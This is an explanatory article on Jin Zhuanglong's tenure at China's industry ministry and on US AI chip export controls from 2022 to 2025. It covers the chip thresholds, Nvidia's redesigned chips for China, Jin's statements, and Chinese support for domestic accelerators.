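# Jin Zhuanglong, China's industry ministry and semiconductor self-reliance under US AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2025

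## Who was Jin Zhuanglong, and what did the United States restrict while he was minister?

Jin Zhuanglong (born 1964) is a Chinese aerospace engineer and former politician who ran the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) from July 2022 to early 2025. MIIT makes China's policy for manufacturing, electronics and telecoms, and oversees the semiconductor industry. Ten weeks after Jin took office, the United States began restricting sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China. It used export controls, which require a licence, often refused, to sell listed goods or technology. The United States tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024, while Jin was still minister.

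### Jin's career and fall

Jin studied missile design at Beihang University in Beijing, joined Shanghai's aerospace bureau in 1989, and was running it by 1998. In 2008 he became general manager of COMAC, the state company that builds China's C919 airliner, and he was its chairman from 2012 to 2017. He then spent five years as executive deputy director of the party office for military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian research and industry also serve the armed forces. American officials cite this policy as a main reason for the chip controls.

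The Communist Party named Jin as MIIT's party secretary on 29 July 2022, just after its disciplinary body had opened an investigation into his predecessor, Xiao Yaqing. Jin became minister soon afterwards. The party and government posts are separate appointments in China, so he also left them on different dates. Li Lecheng replaced him as party secretary on 28 February 2025, after Jin had been out of public view for some months, and Jin ceased to be minister on 30 April.

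Jin's expulsion from the party became final on 29 October 2026. Sina's *工信部原党组书记、部长金壮龙被开除党籍处分* (2026) gives the official wording from a communiqué that the state news agency Xinhua released that day. The party's Central Committee approved a report by the disciplinary commission on Jin's "serious violations of discipline and law", and confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him. This stock phrase names no particular offence and does not mention chip policy. Journalists had already connected his removal in 2025 with anti-corruption investigations in the defence industry, where he made his career, but this is not an official finding.

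### What MIIT controls and what it shares

MIIT drafts industrial policy, supervises product standards, certifies telecoms equipment and approves investment projects in industry and communications. It and the finance ministry manage the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund), through which the state invests in chip companies. MIIT also oversees a telecoms think tank and seven universities, including Jin's alma mater.

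MIIT does not run chip policy alone. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, helps decide which projects get support. For example, in March 2021 the NDRC issued a notice on the official lists of chip projects and software companies jointly with MIIT, the finance ministry, and the customs and tax administrations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's New Semiconductor Policies*. The Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade and most replies to the US government. In December 2024 it condemned the new American controls as economic coercion, according to Zhu (2024) in *China's chip industry resilient amid US export controls*. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and AI services offered to the public, while MIIT keeps some powers over cybersecurity. Because a Chinese measure on AI chips can come from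 any of several bodies, it is easy to credit Jin's ministry with too much.

### Accelerators, memory and chipmaking tools

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations AI models require, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known come from Nvidia, an American company that started out designing graphics chips.

Accelerators are used both to train AI models and to run them. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the speed of each chip and the speed of the links between them both matter. Running a finished model to produce answers for users is called inference. A language model generates its answer a small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each piece, so memory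 speed often limits how quickly the model can answer.

Manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in layers and place it right beside the accelerator to supply data quickly. Without HBM, a fast chip is idle much of the time.

A country that cannot buy accelerators can try to make them, but it needs HBM and chipmaking tools, which few places supply. According to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs for making them. The tightest bottleneck is lithography, in which a machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*,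 from a Washington think tank, concludes that this should "in principle" keep China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre level, the most advanced generations of manufacturing. The block does not prevent manufacturing with older generations, which can still produce a usable accelerator.

### October 2022: two tests for a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the American export rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published after the announcement of 7 October, applied the new control to a chip only if the chip met two conditions at once.

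One was a score of 4,800 or more. The score, which the bureau later named total processing performance (TPP), is simple to work out:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length adjusts for this. For example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800. The rule excludes the higher speeds, often advertised by manufacturers, that a chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data.

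The other condition was that the chip's links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second or more, not counting traffic with memory. Nvidia's A100, then a standard accelerator for AI work, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link carries exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Most applications to sell such a chip to China faced a presumption of denial.

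The same package also restricted chip production in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the factories that suppliers needed a licence to equip: those making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with modern three-dimensional transistors, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would judge those for foreign-owned plants in China case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such production.

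The rule also covered many chips made outside the United States, because their makers rely on American software or equipment. But US allies had not joined the controls. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), a law firm's client briefing, noted within days that the long-term effect would depend heavily on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar controls.

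Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of the A100 with the same computing speed but a slower link. Nvidia's datasheet gives the link speed as 400 gigabytes a second. The A800's score was still 4,992, but it met only one of the new control's conditions, so it needed no licence under that control. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Reprogramming mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made a slower version of its newer H100 in the same way and called it the H800.

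One analyst, quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, called the slower link a significant downgrade for data centres that depend on thousands of chips. But a year later the bureau said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The bureau had a reason to put this strongly because it was arguing for a wider rule, though it also had intelligence reporting and a year of industry comments to draw on.

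### October 2023: performance density

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the end of the link test. Ending the test was enough to restrict the A800, whose score was already above 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials attributed the chip's restriction to a new "performance density" threshold, but that threshold wasn't needed to restrict it.

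Density is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop Chinese buyers from ordering a larger number of small chips and combining them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses it to define two tiers of data-centre chips:

- Chips with a score of 4,800 or more, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more, need a licence, with a presumption of denial for China.
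- Chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, require the seller to notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether to ask for a licence.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around these limits. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points under the 2,400 line. Because the score is above 1,600, the density limit also applies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9, below the 3.2 line, and the H100's as 19.4. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification. A chip scoring above 2,400 could have stayed outside the rule only with a density under 1.6, which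 would have required more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area the H20's figures imply.

Some guides overstated the restrictions on the lower tier. For instance, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists these chips as prohibited in China, but the rule allowed their sale if the US government raised no objection.

| Chip | Score (TPP) | Link speed, GB/s | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
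|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not yet on sale | free |

With the link test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 a fast link again, at 900 gigabytes a second according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The rule set no limit on memory either, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The H100 is almost seven times as fast at raw arithmetic. But before mass production began, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The 2023 limits applied to computing power, which matters most in training, and left considerable room for a chip suited to inference.

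Chinese companies had also been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The new rule required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and it extended licensing to countries that chips might pass through on their way there. It also added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips, and their subsidiaries, to the Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers may not freely sell to, so foreign factories needed a licence to make chips for them. The bureau only asked for comments on rented computing power, so a Chinese firm could still use restricted chips over the internet.

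The redesigns annoyed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes her telling a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip around an export-control threshold to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The H20 went into mass production in the second quarter of 2024, and the United States did not restrict it for about a year.

### December 2024: memory and more tools

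The first two rounds covered accelerators and the tools for making advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Chinese firms could still buy HBM on its own and mount it on accelerators they had designed themselves. The third round came on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on HBM, including foreign-made HBM that depends on American technology, and on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. Some of that software lets older machines produce advanced chips, which is valuable to China because it cannot buy the newest machines. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

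By 2024, the United States openly stated that its controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. The second aim directly opposes self-reliance, China's goal of making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off its supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) acknowledges that China responded to the earlier controls by funding new factories and domestic toolmakers, and gives this as a reason for further controls.

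Foreign-made tools had been the largest gap in the equipment controls. Under the new rule, the United States claimed authority over listed tools bound for China if they contained any American-made chip, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected in its memorandum *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that both countries would announce related controls in exchange, so part of the restrictions depended on those two governments. Exporters did not have to comply with the memory controls until 31 December, which gave suppliers four more weeks to ship.

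Chinese companies played down the new round. NAURA, a leading toolmaker and one of the 140, told investors that the effect would be limited because over 90% of its revenue came from inside China, Zhu reported. This is weak reassurance, since the Entity List restricts what a company can buy, not where it sells. NAURA also said it had built up a domestic supply chain, which is more relevant, though this is the company's own account.

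The December rule left the 2023 thresholds for accelerators unchanged. The H20, with its HBM already mounted, stayed on sale in China until Washington required a licence for it in April 2025, the month Jin lost his ministerial post. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) reports that eight months later the US president approved sales of the H200, a much faster chip.

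## What did Jin and other Chinese officials say about the controls?

Jin said little in public about the American controls. As minister he criticised US pressure on Chinese technology at least twice, but he usually mentioned chips as one industry among many, or not at all. The commerce and foreign ministries made most of the protests.

### The emergency meetings of October 2022

In its first known response, MIIT called executives from leading chip companies to a series of closed-door meetings in the two weeks after Washington announced the first controls, according to Bloomberg's *China Summons Chip Firms for Emergency Talks After US Curbs* (2022). The companies included Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most promising memory makers, and Dawning, which builds supercomputers. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that officials seemed unsure how to proceed. The officials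 promised support and did not hint at retaliation. They stressed that Chinese demand for computing equipment would keep the affected companies in business.

Many of the executives thought the controls would doom their industry. One of the sources said YMTC warned that its own future might be in jeopardy. The officials' reassurance was about sales, but much of the problem was supply. Biren, a designer of AI accelerators, depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Bloomberg reported that no Chinese company could take over the work. But Biren said, after consulting lawyers, that it expected no effect.

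Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. YMTC said reports that its executives had attended an MIIT meeting were inaccurate, but the meetings may still have happened without them. The ministry did not answer a request for comment. Bloomberg named no officials, so its report is evidence about MIIT but not about Jin personally.

Ministers could not have promised much that month because the Communist Party was holding its five-yearly congress. The research firm Fathom China wrote in a note quoted by Bloomberg that ministers could not decide such matters without the top leaders, who were busy. Xi Jinping called for technological self-reliance in his speech at the congress but did not directly address the new controls.

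### Jin's statements in 2023

Jin set out his priorities in an interview with Xinhua, the state news agency, on 2 January 2023. He wanted officials to find the weak links in core technologies and components and pool resources to fix them, so that major industrial chains would become "more independent and controllable", a standard Chinese phrase for supply that foreigners cannot cut off. Xinhua's English account, *Minister stresses stabilizing industrial economy, boosting advantages* (2023), mentions neither chips nor the United States.

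He went further the next month in a long article for *Qiushi*, the party's main magazine. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes, noted that Jin never mentioned semiconductors, although Washington was then close to persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales to Chinese chipmakers. He wrote instead of "weak links", a term that usually refers to China's dependence on foreign chips, jet engines and software. He did, however, write that American technology curbs had made China's situation worse in recent years, according to Bloomberg's summary.

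Jin had several chances to discuss chips in March 2023. China Daily's *R&D of 6G, other future tech to get high priority* (2023) reports that he promised faster work on 6G at a press conference on 1 March, and that his ministry's list of cutting-edge technologies also included humanoid robots, the metaverse and quantum technology. Four days later, when he took questions at the opening of the annual legislative session, he called for breakthroughs in basic components, software and materials, and in flagship products such as large aircraft and machine tools (Qingdao Morning Post, 2023). Basic components could include chips, but he did not list chips among the flagship products.

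Others at the session were more direct. Semiconductors were a hot topic among delegates, according to Global Times' *Industry representatives call for doubling down on chip tech breakthroughs* (2023), and Feng Xingya, general manager of the carmaker GAC, called for greater use of domestic chips.

Jin did name integrated circuits on 27 March at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing where Chinese leaders address foreign executives. China Securities Journal (2023) reported that he grouped them with new energy, biomedicine and medical equipment as industries that needed better global coordination of resources. He also promised to open manufacturing further to foreign investors and to look after their investments. This emphasis differed from "independent and controllable", but the two were compatible because China wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers and still needed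 them in the meantime.

Jin did not visibly change his subject after the second round of controls in October 2023. At a symposium ten weeks later, he spoke about new industrialization (the leadership's programme for upgrading industry) and China's fourteenth year as the world's largest manufacturer, according to Xinhua's *China in full swing to promote new industrialization* (2023).

### Jin's statements in 2024

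The newspaper *People's Daily* published an interview with Jin on 10 January 2024, and MIIT published a longer, overlapping essay by him on 28 February. In the interview, translated in CSIS's *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024), Jin called for strengthening the technical base of AI: computing power, algorithms, models and data. He did not mention the United States when he described the challenges facing industry.

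Jin's clearest criticism is in his essay *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress*, where he wrote that the United States regarded China as its "most important strategic competitor" and had "constantly constrained and suppressed" its advanced manufacturing. That passage does not mention export controls or chips. Integrated circuits appear later, in a list of digital industries that China should improve.

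Much of the interview matches the essay almost word for word, but it skips the essay's passage on China's problems and goes straight to the country's advantages. The missing passage contained both the criticism of the United States and Jin's admission that China had "conspicuous shortcomings" in core technologies. The simplest explanation is that a mass-circulation newspaper wanted a more optimistic text, not that anyone objected to criticism of Washington in particular.

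In June Jin published a second article in *Qiushi*, on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Qiu (2024), in *Accelerating the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*, summarises Jin as arguing that such growth would speed up new industrialization.

Jin came closer to discussing chip policy at a press conference on 5 July. He named the state's chip investment fund as one of three funds that would draw private money into key fields and weak links, as China Daily's *Firms to get support for future tech, products* (2024) also reported. In the Chinese transcript in China Electronics News, he called the external environment "complex and severe" but did not say who had made it so. Hong Qunlian, a researcher at the state planning agency's institute, told China Daily that companies needed breakthroughs in "key technologies like chips".

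### Jin's argument about AI

Jin also explained in the February essay why he thought AI mattered so much. He began with three industrial revolutions, the first of which was based on steam and led by Britain from the 1760s. Germany and the United States used electricity to catch up with Britain and France from the late 1860s, and Japan joined the leading powers after the 1940s, in the age of atomic energy and computers. China missed all three, fell behind and was left at the mercy of stronger countries. Jin concluded that countries get ahead by seizing a new technology early.

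He then described AI as the technology leading the next revolution and wrote that China had an early advantage in parts of information technology and new energy. To keep the initiative, he wrote, China had to master "key and core technologies" and build supply chains that were "independently controllable, safe, and reliable". On this view, a country that relies on others for such technologies can lose its chance when they stop selling them.

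The last step concerns how China should use AI. Jin wrote that the most important focus for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, was their use in production, where he expected very fierce international competition. He had called this only "one focus" in the Chinese text of the January interview, and the English translation omits that sentence. He thought China was well placed because it had vast amounts of data, many possible uses, a large home market and good digital infrastructure. Its factories also needed modernising. He therefore wanted both general models and specialised ones for particular industries.

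The history Jin described supports this emphasis on use more than it supports making everything at home. Japan did not invent the computer, and its electronics companies built their early success partly on technology licensed from American firms. But Japan was an American ally, and by 2024 China could not count on the same access.

Jin wanted more computing power but did not explain where the accelerators would come from if the controls stayed in place. His focus on production makes this problem somewhat smaller, because factories mostly run finished models, and the 2023 controls left more room for that work. Jin did not make this connection himself.

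### Security, but not the dangers of AI

Jin often wrote about security, by which he meant the security of data, networks and supply chains. He called for stronger protection of industrial data in the essay's section on AI, and repeated Xi's instruction to make industrial security a top priority. He also told officials to identify "risk points" from disruptive technology, meaning the risk that a foreign breakthrough might let competitors overtake industries in which China led. Neither the essay nor the January interview discusses the risk that people might misuse powerful AI or lose control of it. At the July press conference, he said that AI was profoundly changing how people work and live, then discussed how China could build an industry around it.

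Jin's silence on these risks is weak evidence of the Chinese government's overall position, because officials from the science ministry did raise them. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, called for the ethical use of AI at the same legislative session where Jin took questions in March 2023, according to China Daily's *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (2023). CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* notes that one of Wang's deputies, Wu Zhaohui, led China's delegation to the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November.

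### Protests from other ministries and industry associations

The foreign and commerce ministries criticized the controls by name. On 8 October 2022, a day after the first announcement, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. The commerce ministry objected to the second round in October 2023, saying Washington was stretching the idea of national security. The day after the third round, in December 2024, the ministry retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons.

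Chinese officials' wording has changed little since. In June 2026, when the US government moved to close more gaps in its chip rules, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian again accused it of abusing export controls in the name of national security, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

Four Chinese industry associations, representing chipmakers, carmakers, internet companies and telecoms firms, joined the protests on 3 December 2024 and warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. Much of their complaint was that the US government kept changing its rules and could cut buyers off at any time. The statements used matching language and appeared on the same day, which suggests that officials coordinated them. MIIT supervises some of these associations, including the Internet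 Society of China, but this does not establish that the ministry, let alone Jin, ordered them to speak.

The commerce minister, Wang Wentao, also met executives of American chip companies that stood to lose sales. He received Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, in November 2023, a few months after China's internet regulator had restricted purchases of Micron's memory chips. In March 2024 he met the heads of Qualcomm and AMD on consecutive days. He told AMD's Lisa Su that he hoped the United States would work with China to draw "clear security boundaries" and give businesses stable expectations, according to MOFCOM's *Minister Wang Wentao Meets with Chair and CEO of AMD Lisa Su*. AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, so it had an interest in where Washington set the limits. With Qualcomm, which mainly makes phone chips, Wang discussed opportunities in AI, cloud computing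 and consumer electronics, according to MOFCOM's *Minister Wang Wentao Meets with President and CEO of Qualcomm Cristiano Amon*.

### Why did Jin say so little?

One explanation is that protesting was the commerce ministry's job, not Jin's. Schaefer and Combs, analysts at the consultancy Trivium China, describe him in *New Industrialization* as the key official responsible for the programme of that name. They present it as a response both to the United States and its allies, which were blocking China's access to advanced technology, and to countries such as Vietnam and India, which were competing with China's cheaper factories. The controls were only part of the problem Jin had to solve. By his own figure, steel, textiles and other traditional industries made up more than 80% of Chinese manufacturing.

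This explains why he left formal protests to others, but not why he avoided the word "semiconductors" in an article about technological weaknesses. A *People's Daily* article on new industrialization in November 2023 openly listed high-end chips among the technologies that needed an all-out effort, so the subject was not taboo. Officials in charge of the domestic economy also sometimes spoke about American pressure. In July 2025 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the state planning agency, said that suppression would only strengthen China's determination and ability to become self-reliant, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. By then, however, Jin had left office and a tariff war had made relations between the two countries more confrontational.

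Deliberate caution fits these details better. Jin had reasons to be careful in February 2023: an anti-corruption investigation had brought down his predecessor, and the authorities had recently detained several prominent chip executives. Publicising plans for chips could also have helped Washington justify more controls, as China's spending on its chip industry did in December 2024. But no official has explained Jin's choice of words, and he may partly have been repeating his leaders' language, as Chinese ministers often do. The whole first part of his February essay was about Xi's views on industry. When Xi and Premier Li Qiang set out the programme in September 2023, the official summary of their remarks called for more secure supply chains but did not mention chips or the United States.

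## How did the ministry support Chinese AI chips, and what came of it?

Jin's ministry did more for Chinese chips than his speeches suggest. It publicly set national targets for computing power and helped oversee a new state chip fund. It also privately told companies to buy fewer foreign chips, and most of the evidence for this comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

### The computing power plan

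MIIT and five other bodies published a plan for China's data centres on 9 October 2023, eight days before the second round of American controls. The others were the internet regulator, the education ministry, the health commission, the central bank and the commission that supervises state-owned companies. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) sets a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10 to the 18th) calculations a second, roughly the power of 500,000 ordinary server processors. AI's share of the target is 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS.

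Such targets help chipmakers because every new data centre needs chips. But the plan sets no quota for Chinese ones, so a data centre full of Nvidia's H20s would count towards the target just as much as one full of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The plan is most explicit about storage, where it promotes "domestically produced key storage components". For processors, it only encourages "secure and trustworthy" hardware and trials of key products, including the graphics chips used for AI.

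This is probably because China was stronger in storage. The plan aims to "further enhance" the competitiveness of Chinese flash storage, which implies that it was already competitive. Chinese accelerators were scarce in 2023, and a quota for them could have slowed construction. Some local governments later went further. In March 2025 Shanghai set a goal of 200 EFLOPS for AI by 2027, with over 70% of it "independently controllable", according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025).

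### Did China meet the target?

MIIT put China's total computing power at 180 EFLOPS for 2022. It had reached 197 EFLOPS by August 2023, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023), and 230 by the end of that year, according to a figure the Chinese government (2024) publicised in July 2024. The total at the end of 2024 was 280 EFLOPS, including 90 for AI, according to MIIT figures published by the Fujian provincial government (2025). Both figures exceeded the plan's targets for that year.

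| End of year | Target, all computing (EFLOPS) | Reported | Target, AI (EFLOPS) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 220 | 230 | 55 | – |
| 2024 | 260 | 280 | 78 | 90 |
| 2025 | 300 | – | 105 | 1,590, probably on another measure |

China added 50 EFLOPS in 2024 and needed only about 20 more in 2025, so it very probably met the overall target. The AI figures are harder to compare. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) quotes an MIIT vice-minister as putting AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025, almost nine times the figure for six months earlier. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of the year. Capacity could hardly have grown that fast, so officials had most likely changed how they measured it.

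One likely change is numerical precision, since chips work faster on shorter numbers. The plan doesn't state a precision, but the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) specifies 32-bit numbers for the 280 EFLOPS. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 performs 19.5 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second and 312 trillion at 16 bits. The plan's 105 EFLOPS would take about 5.4 million A100s if measured at 32 bits, but about 340,000 if measured at 16 bits.

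Estimates also differ in what they count. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, as 谷 reported, eight times MIIT's figure. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), from CAICT, the telecoms think tank that MIIT oversees, gives 230 EFLOPS for infrastructure in 2023 but 435 for servers shipped over six years.

A country's total computing power does not show whether it can train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because chips scattered among small data centres cannot easily work together on training. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) estimates that training a large foundation model takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 accelerators, while small and medium-sized centres are enough to adapt or run models. It also found that use of China's AI data centres was uneven, and that those led by local governments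 and state-owned companies needed to become more useful. The 2023 plan may have contributed to this, because it set targets for the number of AI computing centres but not for how much they should be used.

### The Big Fund and research competitions

The third phase of the Big Fund began on 24 May 2024. Its registered capital is 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), according to company records, slightly more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry is the largest of 19 shareholders, with about 17%, and six big state-owned banks together hold about a third. The other shareholders include the China Development Bank's investment arm and companies owned by local governments.

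MIIT is not a shareholder. Its influence comes from helping to oversee the fund, which buys stakes in companies instead of giving them grants. This makes it hard to separate MIIT's role from those of the finance ministry and the fund's managers.

The third phase also came too late to explain the Chinese accelerators on sale when Jin left office. The banks told their shareholders they expected to pay in their money over ten years, and the fund set up its first two large investment vehicles only on 31 December 2024. The two earlier phases had more time to have an effect, and they invested in SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which makes Ascend chips for Huawei. But they began in 2014 and 2019, before Jin became minister.

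MIIT offered smaller, more targeted support through competitions, in which it publishes a technical goal and companies and research institutes apply to meet it. MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) offered subsidies and other help for data centre technology. It is dated 18 February 2025, ten days before Jin lost his party post. The *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), a guide for applicants to a later competition, sets the goal of a training chip that reaches at least 90% of the 16-bit speed of leading foreign training chips by 2027.

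### Steering buyers away from foreign chips

Chinese regulators also use window guidance, which means giving companies informal instructions that are not legally binding. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by the Taipei Times, that several regulators, including MIIT, had been discouraging companies from buying the H20. They wanted companies to rely on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing-based designer of AI chips. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and MIIT did not respond to its questions.

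According to those sources, officials avoided a ban because they did not want to handicap Chinese AI start-ups or increase tension with the United States. They would still tolerate foreign chips if companies needed them to build the best AI systems. Officials also meant the guidance to prepare companies for further American restrictions, and Washington restricted the H20 seven months later.

But some companies ignored the guidance and hurried to stock up on H20s in case they were restricted, while buying some Huawei chips to please officials. The guidance may have helped Huawei, but Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, still rose from $10.3 billion to $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

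The reported pressure on other industries mostly concerned non-AI chips. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that MIIT had asked electric carmakers, including BYD and Geely, to buy more Chinese automotive chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that officials had told state-owned telecom operators to replace foreign processors in their networks by 2027. That order mainly threatened Intel and AMD, which make the general-purpose processors in most servers. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

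In December 2023 the finance ministry and MIIT issued public standards that steered government offices towards computers with "secure and reliable" processors, and a state testing centre published a list of approved products. All 18 processors on the first list were general-purpose chips from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported that MIIT added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list only in late 2025, under Jin's successor, Li Lecheng.

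### Chinese accelerators at the end of Jin's tenure

Chinese brands supplied about 30% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2024, by IDC's count, and Huawei was by far the largest of them. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's new Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and five times that of the H20. But the H20 had faster memory and ran Nvidia's established software, so many companies still preferred it. Huawei was also only beginning to ship the 910C in volume in early 2025, and most of its customers had the older 910B.

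Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. But Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Both figures may be right, because Kessler was talking about production and Huawei had a stockpile. CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for shell companies buying on Huawei's behalf. Early sales of Ascend chips therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make.

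Memory was another weakness. Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung, and the December 2024 US controls cut off that supply. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. In September 2025, Huawei announced that it had developed its own HBM for chips due in 2026.

The third problem was software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have to adapt them to run on other companies' chips. In 2024, users of Ascend chips complained to the Financial Times about crashes and poor documentation. Cooperation between model developers and chipmakers later improved. In August 2025, the AI company DeepSeek said it had tailored an 8-bit number format in its new model to the next generation of Chinese chips, according to the Henan provincial government's *China's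 intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). But in September 2026, Huawei was still aiming to make every AI model run on Ascend chips, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

Cambricon was much smaller, with revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan in 2024. It lost money over the year but made its first quarterly profit in the last three months.

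### The United States relaxes its limits and China tightens its own

In July 2025, the US government said it would grant export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had restricted three months earlier. In August, Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials had become less welcoming of Nvidia's chips. The internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20. In September it told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. These measures went well beyond the 2024 guidance and came after Jin had ceased to be minister.

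The same thing happened with the H200. Seven months after President Trump approved its sale, Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies needed their own government's permission to import the chips, so American reluctance was not the only cause. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

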